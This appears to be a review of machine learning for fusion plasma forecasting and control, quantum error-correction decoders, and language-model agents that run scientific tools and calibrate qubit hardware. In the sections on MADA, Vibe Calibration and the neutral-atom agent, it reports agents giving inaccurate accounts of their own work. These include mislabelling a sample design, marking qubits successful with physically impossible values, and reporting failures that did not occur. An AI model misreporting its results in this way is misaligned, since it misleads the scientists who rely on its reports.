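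PanoMHD keeps the phase information that IGNITE drops. It combines the signals from two magnetic sensors into two spectrograms, one showing the strength they share and the other showing the phase difference between them. In one test discharge, it reproduced an instability at about 20 kilohertz and the fall in plasma pressure that followed. Its pressure predictions had an R² of 0.987, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.957 for an earlier model that also used laser measurements. However, pressure often changes little in 50 milliseconds, and the main comparison leaves out the simple forecast of no change.

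Noh and colleagues also report identifying the plasma's high- and low-confinement states with 97.3 percent accuracy, compared with 94.5 percent for an older classifier, but the two figures measure different things. The 97.3 percent is how often the team's own classifier gave the same result on PanoMHD's predicted signals as on the real ones. If the classifier makes the same mistake on both, that counts as a success. The figure is therefore good evidence that the predicted signals resemble the real ones, but weaker evidence that the classification is right.

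**SpectralTF-MAE** estimates one plasma instrument's spectrum from another's, rather than forecasting. The first instrument needs a beam of neutral atoms to measure the ions and often has no data, while the second records X-rays that the plasma emits anyway. The model can estimate the first spectrum from the second with an R² of 0.973. ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on photographs, reached 0.969 after the same fine-tuning, so training on plasma data made little difference on this task. It helped more in the opposite direction, where SpectralTF-MAE reached 0.95 and ResNet-50 reached 0.90. SpectralTF-MAE also had the best result on 9 of 12 measures of temperature and density.

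### The TokaMark benchmark

These results come from different machines and different tasks, so they cannot show which model is best. *TOKAMARK* (Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) provides a common test for models of MAST, with 14 tasks in four groups. A model's score is its typical error divided by the normal spread of the signal, so lower is better. Always guessing the average gives a score between about 0.5 and 1, depending on the task.

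| Group of tasks | Better of two baseline networks | TokaMind without pretraining | TokaMind with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the plasma's present shape and field | 0.135 | 0.104 | 0.105 |
| Predicting shape, field and currents 25 ms ahead | 0.134 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Following temperature, density and emitted light | 0.343 | 0.273 | 0.278 |
| Predicting instabilities and signs of disruption 100 ms ahead | 0.326 | 0.353 | 0.301 |

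TokaMind first learned to restore many kinds of signal, a stage called pretraining, and then specialised in one task. Pretraining made almost no difference in the first three groups but helped in the last, where the version without it did worse than the baseline. With pretraining, TokaMind beat every baseline on 13 of the 14 tasks.

The remaining task was to predict the spectrum of magnetic fluctuations over the next 100 milliseconds. TokaMind scored 0.651, the best baseline scored 0.649, and always guessing the average scored 0.653, so none of the models learned much about it. A statement such as "slightly stronger magnetic fluctuations after the heating power rises" is the same kind of forecast over a longer period.

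The scores for the other disruption-related tasks are better, but they are averages over whole discharges, most of which are calm. A low average error does not show that a model predicts the rare moment when the plasma collapses.

Most of these teams also choose their test discharges at random, and the scores in the table come from such a split. This is a problem because physicists often repeat a discharge with small changes, so near-copies can end up in both the training data and the test. Rousseau and colleagues therefore also trained the baselines on earlier experimental campaigns and tested them on the last two. On one task, predicting an X-ray signal that drops when the plasma loses its heat, one network's error rose from 0.27 to 3.06, while simply repeating the last reading gave an error of 0.16. They suspect that changes to the sensors between campaigns may be responsible.

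IGNITE and FusionMAE also used random splits. Forecasting next month's experiment is more like the harder test, so the published results for these models are probably too optimistic for that purpose.

### Control during a discharge

The tests of these five models used recorded discharges. PACMAN, a system from Princeton University and its plasma physics laboratory, has run models on DIII-D during live discharges. Nuclear News covered the laboratory's announcement in September 2026, but *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) had already described five of the experiments the previous November.

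PACMAN repeats the same cycle throughout a discharge, usually every 5 to 50 milliseconds. It collects the latest measurements, checks them for faults, runs its models, converts their output into commands and keeps those commands within fixed limits. In the five experiments, the models did the following:

- One set the heating power to reach a target pressure and improve confinement.
- One predicted tearing, a disturbance that breaks and reconnects magnetic field lines, so that PACMAN could aim microwaves at the place where it would form.
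- One predicted sudden bursts at the plasma's edge and passed the probability to a separate control program.
- One detected waves driven by fast particles, and PACMAN adjusted the heating beams in response.
- One helped control whole profiles, such as the plasma's density from centre to edge.

The last step can be simple, as it is in the tearing controller. When the predicted probability rises above 10 percent, PACMAN redirects one microwave source. Above 20 percent it redirects a second, and so on. An operator can understand and change these thresholds without knowing how the network calculates the probability.

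The profile controller, unlike IGNITE, uses a learned representation to speed up the search for control commands. A small network turns profiles of 33 points each into about ten numbers, chosen so that the plasma's response to heating and gas is roughly linear in them. The same network converts the profiles that the physicists want. An optimiser then takes at most 10 milliseconds to find commands that bring the plasma's numbers close to the target numbers. Without the roughly linear response, this search could be much slower, even if the numbers described the plasma well.

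People choose the targets and limits beforehand, but nobody approves the individual commands, and the cycle includes no language model. If an essential measurement fails, the model that needs it does not run. If two controllers send conflicting commands, PACMAN sends neither. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad command, and suggest an automatic safe shutdown. PACMAN is also too slow for some vertical movements of the plasma, which can end in a disruption in less than a millisecond.

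The need for speed also limits the size of the models. The five take between 0.2 and 15 milliseconds to run, and the tool that converts most of them for DIII-D's control computers can handle files of about 3 megabytes. PanoMHD has 457 million parameters, which would need 1.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. Large plasma models, and the agents that run fusion simulations, are therefore better suited to use between discharges, when there is time to check a forecast before anyone acts on it.

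## Error syndromes and decoders in quantum computers

A superconducting quantum processor completes a round of error checks in about a microsecond, thousands of times faster than PACMAN's control cycle. It can't read the protected data without destroying them, and it can't keep a spare copy because an unknown quantum state can't be copied. The decoder therefore has to infer the errors from parity checks alone.

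### The three-bit repetition code

The simplest code repeats one bit three times, so 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The quantum version turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. One parity check compares bits 1 and 2, and another compares bits 2 and 3. Each gives 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. Both checks give 0 for 000 and 111, so their results contain no information about α and β, and the checks leave the superposition intact.

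Suppose each bit flips with probability 0.01, independently of the others. Every syndrome then has two possible explanations.

| Syndrome | Likelier explanation | Probability | Other explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | No flips | 0.970299 | All three bits flipped | 0.000001 |
| (1,0) | Bit 1 flipped | 0.009801 | Bits 2 and 3 flipped | 0.000099 |
| (1,1) | Bit 2 flipped | 0.009801 | Bits 1 and 3 flipped | 0.000099 |
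| (0,1) | Bit 3 flipped | 0.009801 | Bits 1 and 2 flipped | 0.000099 |

The syndrome (1,0) can come from a flip of bit 1 alone, which has probability 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99, or from flips of bits 2 and 3 together, which have probability 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.01. The first is 99 times as likely, so a sensible decoder flips bit 1 back.

This is wrong one time in a hundred. If the stored bits were 000 and bits 2 and 3 flipped, the processor holds 011. Flipping bit 1 gives 111, so the stored bit has changed from 0 to 1. Physicists call this a logical error. Both checks now give 0, as they would after a correct repair, so a clean syndrome after a correction is no evidence that the correction was right.

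Adding up the right-hand column gives a total failure probability of 0.000298, about 34 times lower than for a single unprotected bit. No decoder, including one trained on data, can do better with these three bits, because the syndrome doesn't contain the information needed to correct the remaining errors. With a five-bit code, the decoder fails only when at least three bits flip, which lowers the failure probability to about 0.00001. The *code distance*, written d, is the smallest number of errors that changes the stored data without disturbing any check. It is 3 for the three-bit code and 5 for the five-bit code.

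### The surface code

The repetition code does not detect phase flips, which turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. The surface code detects both bit flips and phase flips. It arranges d × d data qubits in a square and places d² − 1 measuring qubits among them, so a distance-7 code needs 49 + 48 = 97 qubits. Each measuring qubit checks the parity of four neighbouring data qubits, or two at the edge. Half of the checks respond to bit flips and half to phase flips.

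The checks can also give wrong results, so the processor repeats them in rounds. Decoders look for *detection events*, which are changes in a check's result from one round to the next. A bit flip in the middle of the square changes the results of two neighbouring checks from then on, which produces two events in the same round. A misread check usually returns to normal in the next round, which produces two events at the same check, one round apart. Stacking the rounds gives a three-dimensional pattern of events, with two dimensions in space and one in time.

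Two errors next to the same check flip it twice and the event disappears, so a chain of errors leaves events only at its two ends. A chain that runs from one edge of the square to the opposite edge leaves no events and changes the stored data.

Many chains can join the same two events, and most differences between them are harmless. *Scalable Neural Decoders for Practical Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation* (Gu, Bonilla Ataides and colleagues, 2026) explains that a decoder only has to determine whether the net effect is a logical error. For one protected qubit held in memory, the answer is a single bit.

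A decoder that processes rounds of syndrome measurements more slowly than the quantum processor produces them builds up a backlog, which slows the computation exponentially. Its latency, the delay between the last measurement and the decoder's answer, also matters because many operations have to wait for that answer. A decoder can process a million rounds a second and still deliver each answer late.

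### Decoding by matching

The most widely used decoders need no training. Higgott and Gidney (2023), in *Sparse Blossom*, describe the method behind version 2 of PyMatching, an open-source program that many researchers use as their standard of comparison. It works in three steps:

1. Draw a point for every check in every round, and a line between two points if a single error could cause events at both. An error at the edge of the square may cause only one event, so its line leads to the boundary.
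2. Give each line the weight log((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of that error. Rare errors get high weights.
3. When events arrive, find the set of lines with the lowest total weight that joins them in pairs or to the boundary.

Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the set of errors with the lowest total weight is the most probable. In the three-bit code, each flip has a weight of about 4.6, so flipping bit 1 has a total weight of 4.6 and flipping bits 2 and 3 has a total weight of 9.2.

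Matching needs no learned representation because engineers designed the circuit and can trace which checks each error would disturb. They still need the error probabilities, which they can estimate from how often checks are disturbed together. Nobody has a comparable description of a plasma. PyMatching is also fast. On one processor core, it decodes a distance-17 code in under a microsecond per round at an error rate of 0.1 percent. Matching also provably corrects every sufficiently small set of errors, and Gu and colleagues point out that neural decoders lack this guarantee.

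Matching has a weakness: it finds the most probable single set of errors, but the decoder needs to determine whether the data changed. Suppose four sets of errors fit the syndrome. One leaves the data intact and has a probability of 5 in a million, while the other three corrupt the data and have a probability of 3 in a million each. Matching picks the first set, although corruption is more likely by 9 to 5.

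Some errors also don't fit the diagram, because a line joins only two points and a combined bit and phase flip can cause four events. *Correlated* matching partly corrects for this by running twice and using the first result to adjust the weights for the second. Other errors are not independent. In *leakage*, a qubit leaves the 0 and 1 states for a third state and can disturb its neighbours for many rounds.

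Gu and colleagues measured the effect of these shortcomings in simulations with an error rate of 0.2 percent. Raising the distance by two cut logical errors by a factor of 5.0 with plain matching, 7.8 with correlated matching and 8.4 with their own neural network, Cascade. The factor was 9.1 with Tesseract, a search program whose accuracy is close to the best possible but which can take a second per experiment. Most of the improvement over plain matching therefore required no learning, at least for the independent errors in this simulation.

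### NVIDIA's Ising Decoding

In April 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA released two small networks that remove the easy errors before PyMatching handles the rest. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The networks are part of NVIDIA's Ising family, which also includes a model for reading hardware-calibration plots.

The input is a block of d × d positions over a number of rounds, with four values at each point. Two record detection events, one for each type of check. The other two give the positions of the checks and whether each covers four data qubits or two. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same filters everywhere in the block. Each filter covers three rows, three columns and three rounds. The Fast model has 912,272 parameters in four layers, and each of its outputs depends on a region nine positions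 wide. The Accurate model has 1,797,764 parameters in six layers, and each output depends on a region thirteen positions wide. Longer error chains don't fit into these regions, so a second decoder has to complete the decoding.

The network predicts which data qubits and check results are wrong. The program works out which events would remain after correcting these errors and passes those events to PyMatching. It then combines the network's corrections with PyMatching's into one answer. This can save time because matching takes longer when there are more events, while the network's running time stays the same.

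The table compares each model combined with plain PyMatching against plain PyMatching alone, for a single block of d rounds. The speed figures include the time taken by both the model and PyMatching. A number above 1 is an improvement, so an accuracy of 2 means half as many logical errors. All the data come from simulations.

| Distance | Error rate | Fast: speed | Fast: accuracy | Accurate: speed | Accurate: accuracy |
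|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.3% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| 13 | 0.6% | 1.83 | 1.27 | 1.72 | 1.76 |
| 21 | 0.3% | 1.88 | 0.70 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 21 | 0.6% | 2.27 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| 31 | 0.6% | 2.75 | 1.44 | 3.42 | 3.21 |

At distance 13 and a 0.3 percent error rate, the Fast model makes decoding slightly slower. PyMatching alone needs 3.38 microseconds per round. With the model, the total is 3.72 microseconds, of which the model takes 2.40 to simplify the syndrome and PyMatching takes 1.32 to decode the result. At 0.6 percent, there are more events to remove and PyMatching alone needs 9.97 microseconds, so adding the model makes decoding faster overall.

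The method gives its best results at an error rate of 0.6 percent, just below the limit of about 0.7 percent above which a larger surface code stops helping. Chamberland and colleagues expect early machines to have fairly high error rates and large codes, which would suit their method. But a computer running so close to the limit needs many qubits, so engineers have good reason to lower the error rate.

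NVIDIA's announcement has better figures for distance 13 and 0.3 percent. At those settings, the Fast model is 2.5 times faster than PyMatching and 1.11 times more accurate, and the Accurate model is 2.25 times faster and 1.53 times more accurate. The Accurate model's timing comes from runs of 104 rounds, compared with 13 in the paper. The noise may also differ, since NVIDIA's product page mentions SI1000, a noise model that imitates superconducting processors, while the paper uses a simpler one.

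Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia releases open AI models for quantum computing tasks* reported that the decoder is "2.5 times faster and three times more accurate", without giving a distance or an error rate. NVIDIA's announcement gives these figures for two different models, the speedup for the Fast model at distance 13 and the threefold accuracy for the Accurate model at distance 31 and a 0.3 percent error rate. Chamberland and colleagues mark the accuracy result as extrapolated. Their measured improvements for the Accurate model at 0.3 percent range from 1.17 to 1.90 between distances 5 and 21 and do not rise steadily with distance, so the 3.02 figure at distance 31 needs a direct test.

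Correlated PyMatching is harder to improve on. Running either small model before it produces more logical errors than running it alone. The errors that the small models leave tend to form long strings across the square, which any matching program then completes the wrong way. A network with 42.6 million parameters did improve on correlated PyMatching, but only up to distance 13.

### AlphaQubit and its successors

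AlphaQubit, from Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI, replaces matching with a neural network. *Learning to Decode the Surface Code with a Recurrent, Transformer-Based Neural Network* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2023) describes training it first on two billion simulated experiments, with noise fitted to Google's Sycamore processor, and then on about 20,000 real ones. On Sycamore's distance-5 code, it made logical errors in 2.75 percent of rounds, compared with 2.92 percent for the best earlier decoder, which was too slow for practical use. AlphaQubit's error rate on the smaller distance-3 code was only slightly higher, at 2.90 percent, because Sycamore's qubits were too noisy for the larger code to help much.

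*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reports that a distance-7 code on Google's next processor, Willow, had an error of 0.143 percent per round, and that errors fell by a factor of 2.14 for each increase of two in distance. AlphaQubit was still far too slow to run alongside the processor, taking about 24 microseconds to decode each round according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026).

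*A scalable and real-time neural decoder for topological quantum codes* (Senior, Edlich and colleagues, December 2025) introduced AlphaQubit 2, which comes in two sizes. The full version is close to the best possible accuracy in simulations up to distance 23. The smaller version takes less than a microsecond per round up to distance 11, but makes about twice as many errors as the full version at that distance. On recorded Willow data, both made fewer errors than Libra, a decoder that combines many matching solutions.

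A much smaller network from Sweden comes fairly close on real data. In *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors*, Lange, Fjeldså and colleagues (2026) trained each model on a single graphics processor. The table gives logical errors per round on Willow for one type of stored data.

| Decoder | Distance 3 | Distance 5 | Distance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaQubit | 0.616% | 0.276% | 0.130% |
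| Lange and colleagues | 0.638% | 0.330% | 0.179% |
| Plain matching | 1.35% | 0.849% | 0.562% |

AlphaQubit outperforms plain matching by a wide margin, but plain matching is a weak baseline. With plain matching, each increase of two in code distance cuts errors on Willow by a factor of only 1.56. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* reports a factor of 2.04 for correlated matching on Google's hardware, which is much closer to AlphaQubit's.

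Lange and colleagues also tested their network with an IBM processor, where a better decoder could not make up for poor qubits. The network's error per round was 1.26 percent on a distance-3 code and 2.48 percent on the distance-5 code that surrounds it, so enlarging the code increased the error. With matching, the error rates were 2.60 and 3.79 percent. In a harder test, they merged two protected qubits for a joint measurement, an operation that computations need. The results agreed as they should in 58.2 percent of runs with the network, 56.2 percent with matching and 54.2 percent with no correction.

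These comparisons all use recorded data. The Willow team ran a matching decoder live on a distance-5 code, with an average latency of 63 microseconds. A group in Shenzhen ran a neural decoder on a distance-3 code and corrected errors as they happened. *Real-time Surface-Code Error Correction Using an FPGA-based Neural-Network Decoder* (2026) reports that this worked about as well as decoding afterwards.

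The strongest design for larger codes is Rapids, published in November by Jin, Yelin and Gu (2026) in *Scaling classical hardware for accurate real-time quantum error correction*. They fitted a network to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. Each layer has its own circuit, so one layer can process a round while the next layer processes the round before it. At distance 19, Rapids takes less than a microsecond per round. Under simulated SI1000 noise of 0.15 percent, it makes nearly 10 times fewer logical errors than matching and 240 times fewer than union-find, which the team describes as the only earlier decoder to run in real time at this distance. To match that accuracy, union-find would need a distance of about 31, which requires 1,921 qubits instead of 721.

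Rapids has a latency of 20 microseconds, much lower than that of the smaller AlphaQubit 2, which Senior and colleagues put at under 500 microseconds and Jin and colleagues at up to a millisecond. But Rapids' latency is still twice the 10 microseconds that planners usually assume when estimating how long a quantum program will take. No processor has yet run a distance-19 surface code, so the accuracy figures depend on how well SI1000 describes future hardware.

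### What a decoder's input contains

A syndrome can be written in words without losing information by listing every detection event, for example "check 12, round 4; check 13, round 4". A summary loses information because "five percent of the checks changed" could describe either scattered errors that any decoder would fix or a chain of errors that has nearly crossed the square.

A plot has to flatten three dimensions into two. If it adds up the rounds, it doesn't show whether two events at the same check came one round apart or forty. Two events one round apart suggest a misread check, which needs no change to the data, while two events forty rounds apart suggest separate errors on data qubits.

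AlphaQubit can also use measurement information that the list of events leaves out. The processor reads a qubit from a continuously varying microwave signal, and ordinary electronics round the result to 0 or 1. A reading with a 0.55 probability of being 1 is rounded to the same result as one with a probability of 0.99, although it is much less certain. Bausch and colleagues gave AlphaQubit these probabilities, along with the probability that the qubit had leaked. In simulations at distance 7, a leakage rate of 0.1 percent raised AlphaQubit's errors by about 30 percent, compared with 60 to 80 percent for correlated matching without leakage information. Matching can also use the readout probabilities, but this slows it down. The Ising networks receive only the events calculated from the rounded results and the layout of the checks.

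AlphaQubit keeps a separate embedding for each check and updates it as new results arrive. The decoder from Lange and colleagues compresses the whole square of checks into one list of 256 numbers for each pair of rounds. This may explain why its error rate is 4 percent above AlphaQubit's at distance 3 but 38 percent above it at distance 7. The 38 percent figure is its best distance-7 result and uses a larger memory for past rounds. With the standard memory size, the gap was 65 percent.

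The layout of the checks matters as much as the amount of memory. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (Yan, Li and Du, 2026) compared five kinds of network on codes up to distance 9. A general-purpose network that received the syndrome as one long list, without information about which checks were neighbours, did not scale to larger codes. Among networks with the layout built in, the amount of training data mattered more than the design, and a simple network trained on ten million examples beat more complex ones trained on fewer.

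A large language model could read a list of detection events and, with the right code, run PyMatching on them. But it takes far longer than a microsecond to produce a single token, so it can only help with error correction before or after the run, such as by choosing a decoder or retraining one when the processor's noise has changed.

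## How a general model runs a specialist

A program called a harness sits between a language model and its tools and carries out the tool calls the model writes. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the conversation so far and a description of each available tool, and adds the result of each call to the next prompt. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

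### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the physicist at DIII-D asks her question about the heating power, and her laboratory has made a plasma-prediction program available as a tool. The call has six steps.

1. The general model reads the tool's description, which is usually all it knows about the tool. If the description doesn't mention that the developers left disrupted discharges out of the training data, the model can't take this into account.
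2. It chooses a tool. A program that "predicts how a discharge will evolve" looks like a good match for a question about stability, even if a separate disruption predictor would be a better one.
3. It turns the question into inputs. "Halfway through" has to become a time, such as 2.5 seconds, and "raise the heating" has to become a number of megawatts. If the physicist gave neither, the model has to look them up, ask her or guess.
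4. The harness sends the request, and the program checks the inputs and runs.
5. The program's output becomes something the general model can read, such as a table, a plot or a few summary figures. The tool's developer usually decides which, and the choice can leave out what the answer depends on.
6. The general model decides what to do next. It can accept the result, change the inputs and run the tool again, try another tool, or reply.

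The check in the fourth step catches only some mistakes. If the model enters the power in watts and the program accepts at most 20 megawatts, the program returns an error and the model can correct the unit. But if the model counts the 2.5 seconds from the start of the current plateau and the program counts from the start of the discharge, the number is still valid, so the program accepts it and predicts the result of a different experiment from the one planned.

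Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can lead to different tool calls and different results, even when the specialist is repeatable. A log of the exact inputs solves part of this problem, because the physicist can then rerun the specialist without the agent.

### The Model Context Protocol and written skills

Without a common format, developers would need a separate connection for every combination of harness and tool. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications to outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool's owner runs a small server program, and any compatible harness can list the server's tools and call them.

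The Model Context Protocol's documentation requires each tool to have a name and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the parameters and their permitted types. Each tool also has a plain-language description and can have an output schema. If a value is out of range, the server should return an error that explains the problem so that the language model can try again. The documentation also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call.

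The current version dates from July 2026. Three of its features, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes in the release announcement, suit scientific tools particularly well:

- A tool can reply that it needs more input. IGNITE needs one second of real measurements to start from, so a tool built on it could ask which earlier discharge to use, and the harness could pass the question to the physicist.
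- A tool can store a large result and return a short label for it. The model gives the label to the next tool, which can then use the full prediction without the model copying out thousands of numbers.
- An extension called Tasks lets the harness start a long job and check on it later.

An input schema describes what a tool accepts, but not when a scientist would use it or what a good result looks like. Developers can put this knowledge in a *skill*. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder that contains a text file of instructions and, if needed, further documents and scripts. The agent starts with only the name and a short description of each skill. It reads the full instructions when they seem relevant to the task, and opens the other files only if it needs them. It can also run a script without reading it, which is useful for work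 such as sorting or curve fitting, where ordinary code needs less computation than a language model and gives more consistent results.

### Time scales

A general model can configure a simulation, get a prediction from a trained specialist model, choose the next experiment in a sequence, or supervise a fast controller by choosing its settings and reviewing its results. Which of these roles is possible depends mostly on how much time the process allows for a response.

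| Process | Time | Possible role for a general model |
|---|---|---|
| One round of error checks on a superconducting processor | About 1 microsecond | Choosing or updating the decoder between runs |
| One cycle of the PACMAN plasma controller | 5 to 50 milliseconds | Proposing targets and limits between discharges |
| One discharge on DIII-D | Several seconds | Comparing forecasts beforehand and analysing the data afterwards |
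| One simulation of a fusion fuel capsule | About 5 minutes | Writing the input and choosing the next design |
| One measurement sweep over a 112-qubit processor | Tens of minutes | Checking the fits and choosing the next measurement |

A call to a language model takes about a second, and longer if the model reasons before it answers. *QMClaw* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical call at 100 to 500 milliseconds. In one second, a superconducting processor completes a million rounds of error checks. A language model a thousand times faster would still be a thousand rounds behind when it finished its first answer, and the backlog would keep growing.

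Hardware drift is slow enough for a general model to handle. Between runs, an agent has plenty of time to notice that logical errors have become more common, order new measurements and load updated error probabilities into a matching decoder. Similarly, an agent could suggest a different threshold for PACMAN's microwave sources after one discharge, and PACMAN would apply it during the next.

### Livermore's assistant for fusion capsules

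In October 2025, a team led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory applied its surrogate-building agents, described in *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy*, to the fuel capsules used at the National Ignition Facility. A capsule contains fusion fuel as a gas, surrounded by a layer of frozen fuel and a shell. X-rays blast away the outside of the shell, which drives the rest inwards and compresses the fuel. The system, called MADA, had to choose five sizes: the radius of the gas, the thickness of the frozen fuel, and the thicknesses of three layers of the shell.

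A planning agent divides the user's request among the others. The simulation agent edits the input file for MARBL, a physics code that takes about five minutes to simulate each capsule. The job-management agent submits runs to a supercomputer and restarts those that fail. The design agent analyses the results and picks new designs. Each agent has a short list of permitted tools, because the team found this a more practical way to build a reliable system than letting the agents write and run arbitrary code.

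The learned specialist is a surrogate called Professor, which the design agent can train by calling a training program. Training typically uses about 3,000 simulations and takes an hour on four processors. Professor receives the five sizes and predicts the density, pressure and temperature inside the capsule over time, along with a curve of the fuel's temperature against its areal density (roughly, density times thickness). The fuel should ignite if this curve crosses a known threshold. One prediction takes about two microseconds.

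In the main test, a user asked for a plan covering 20 designs and told the agent to wait for confirmation before running it. The agent then looked at Professor's plots as images, judged which designs ignited, and proposed 20 more. One design crossed the threshold in the first round, 15 in the second, and all 20 in the ninth.

Professor's two-microsecond speed was less of an advantage here than it sounds. Running nine rounds of 20 designs in MARBL would take 15 hours of computing at five minutes per design, while the 3,000 training simulations take 250 hours. A surrogate saves computing time only if people or optimisers use it for thousands of designs. It also lets a user move a slider and see the effect at once.

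The published records suggest that the agent made two errors in its own part of the work. It described its first 20 designs as a Latin hypercube sample, a standard way to spread points evenly over all the variables. But in the first ten designs all five sizes increase together, and some gas radii are closer together than the method allows. A short sampling program would have avoided this. The agent also named a best design with an areal density of 0.21 grams per square centimetre, but the same five sizes appear in the final round with a value of 0.18. That difference is as large as the whole spread among the final 20 designs, so the ranking is not very reliable. Reading values off plots could explain the difference.

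The improvement from 1 design in 20 to all 20 is too large for such errors to explain. However, the team doesn't report running the final designs through MARBL, and nobody built a capsule. The team acknowledges that a conventional optimiser would have succeeded at this task, but argues that the agent is easier to redirect because a user can change the goal in plain English.

A follow-up from March 2026, *Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Design Exploration on High Performance Computing Systems*, applied MADA to instabilities that spoil the compression of the fuel. It added an agent that builds the simulation's geometry. The system directed 1,800 simulations on the Tuolumne supercomputer, using earlier results to choose later ones.

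### Vibe Calibration on 112 qubits

Unlike in MADA, the tools in the main quantum examples are ordinary measurement and analysis code, so these examples show how well an agent can run an experiment but not how well it can use a learned specialist model.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Calibration*, built an agent that calibrates the hardware of superconducting processors. They wrote the experts' procedure as a skill structured as a decision tree. For each qubit, the agent first finds the frequency for reading it, then the frequency that drives it, then the pulse strength that flips it, and finally how long it keeps its state. Each measurement runs an existing script with adjustable settings, and its result must pass a test. For example, a fitted curve needs an R² above 0.9 before the agent may save the fitted value. If a test fails, the agent repeats the measurement, goes back to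 an earlier one or drops the qubit.

To prepare the skill, experts supervised every step on a one-qubit device, then helped with unfamiliar errors on a 16-qubit device. The team also fine-tuned an open Qwen model on 120 examples of steps that an operator had approved. The agent calibrated the 112-qubit processor only after this preparation.

The agent calibrated 108 of the 112 qubits in 4.7 hours. The team estimates that an expert would need 18 to 24 hours for the whole processor. A direct comparison on 16 qubits supports a speedup of this size. The agent took 0.6 hours and the expert 3.8, and their results agreed on 14 qubits.

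Across the full processor, the agent's calibration was faster than the expert's but not as good. Qubits kept their energy for a median of 96 microseconds in both the agent's and the expert's measurements, but the relation between α and β lasted a median of 7.9 microseconds with the agent's settings and 14.4 with the expert's. The expert had tuned each qubit to the point where stray magnetic fields disturb it least, and the agent only came near it. Xu and colleagues correctly attribute this difference to the choice of operating point and not to a fault in the device, but finding a good operating point is part of calibration.

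The paper's claim that the run had no human intervention is true only in a narrow sense. The 4.7 hours include time for reconnecting cables by hand, and automated scripts had completed the slow work of arranging the magnetic settings before the published transcript begins. The last measurement in the transcript failed on all 25 qubits of one group. The agent tried to repeat it with new settings but could not transfer its script to the control computer. It ended the session with the failure listed in its report.

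The same report marked the other 83 qubits as successful, with median coherence times from about 19 to 3,433 microseconds. The upper figure is physically impossible because this kind of coherence can last at most twice as long as the qubit keeps its energy, a time the agent had just measured at a median of about 70 microseconds. Testing how well a curve fits the data cannot catch such an error. The transcript's 83 successes also don't match the 102 in the main results, although Xu and colleagues present both as the same run.

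The team also tested whether the agent would follow a new skill, giving it instructions for a different 16-qubit chip. It followed them in all six sessions, with one brief slip that it corrected itself. Another version of the same Qwen model, fine-tuned on facts about calibration instead of approved steps, did not follow them cleanly in any of five sessions. In one case it used two pulse settings, as in its training, although the new skill required three. Fine-tuning a model on a laboratory's old procedure can therefore make it worse at following the new one.

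### Ninety days with a neutral-atom processor

A neutral-atom processor holds single atoms in focused laser beams and uses other lasers to run its gates. The lasers drift, so physicists have to recalibrate them repeatedly. In *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that helped with this for 90 days and logged 877 tasks. The agent used general models from the GLM family without fine-tuning, so a laboratory may not need to train its own model for this kind of work.

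The agent has twelve skills. Seven explain how to use particular instruments or control interfaces, such as the meter that measures the laser frequencies, and five cover calibration procedures. If the laboratory replaces an instrument, its staff may need to change only that instrument's skill.

The agent chooses a measurement and its settings, and a fixed program called a runner carries it out through the laboratory's control software. The agent is therefore supervising a fast controller and never times a laser pulse itself. To align a laser, for example, the agent measures the beam's effect on each row and column of atoms, moves a mirror slightly, and measures again until the effect is even enough. The mirror's software limits each step to 2 volts, even if the agent requests more.

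The experimentalist starts each piece of work, approves changes to the skills, and decides what to do when something falls outside the written procedures. Instrument readings from a single moment may not show the cause of a problem. In one case the cooling laser was 107 megahertz from its proper frequency. The agent took a second reading seven seconds later and found it 565 megahertz away, while the other five lasers had hardly moved. It stopped and asked the experimentalist, who explained that someone had just adjusted the laser by hand. A simple alarm would also have stopped the experiment, since both readings were far outside the 30-megahertz limit, but the agent also checked whether the frequency was still changing and asked a useful question.

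Much also depended on the code and documentation around the model. When the agent wrote its own fitting script, it sometimes reported that an experiment had failed when only a single fit had. Its decisions became more stable once the team required it to use the laboratory's existing fitting routine, which tries several starting points. The agent also spent minutes asking which settings to change before a scan, until the team explained each setting in the skill.

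The 877 records show that a laboratory could keep using such an agent for three months. Guo and colleagues did not compare it with a person or a conventional script, so the records don't show whether it saved the physicists any time or made better decisions than they would have.

### QMClaw and routine decisions

Xu's and Guo's agents both leave the measurements to fixed code but let a language model decide what to do next. Fan and colleagues argue that code should make most of these decisions too. Their system, QMClaw, has three layers. Written rules handle the standard steps. If no rule applies, the second layer uses patterns from past calibration records, such as how often physicists repeated a frequency scan before moving on. A language model interprets the user's request at the start, but it helps with calibration decisions only if the first two layers have no answer. If its solution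 works and the same problem comes up again, the solution can become a new rule.

The team's main argument is speed. A rule takes 0.19 microseconds to evaluate, which makes it at least 500,000 times faster than a language-model call. But this matters little if each decision follows a measurement that takes minutes, as on Xu's processor, because faster decisions would not shorten the measurements.

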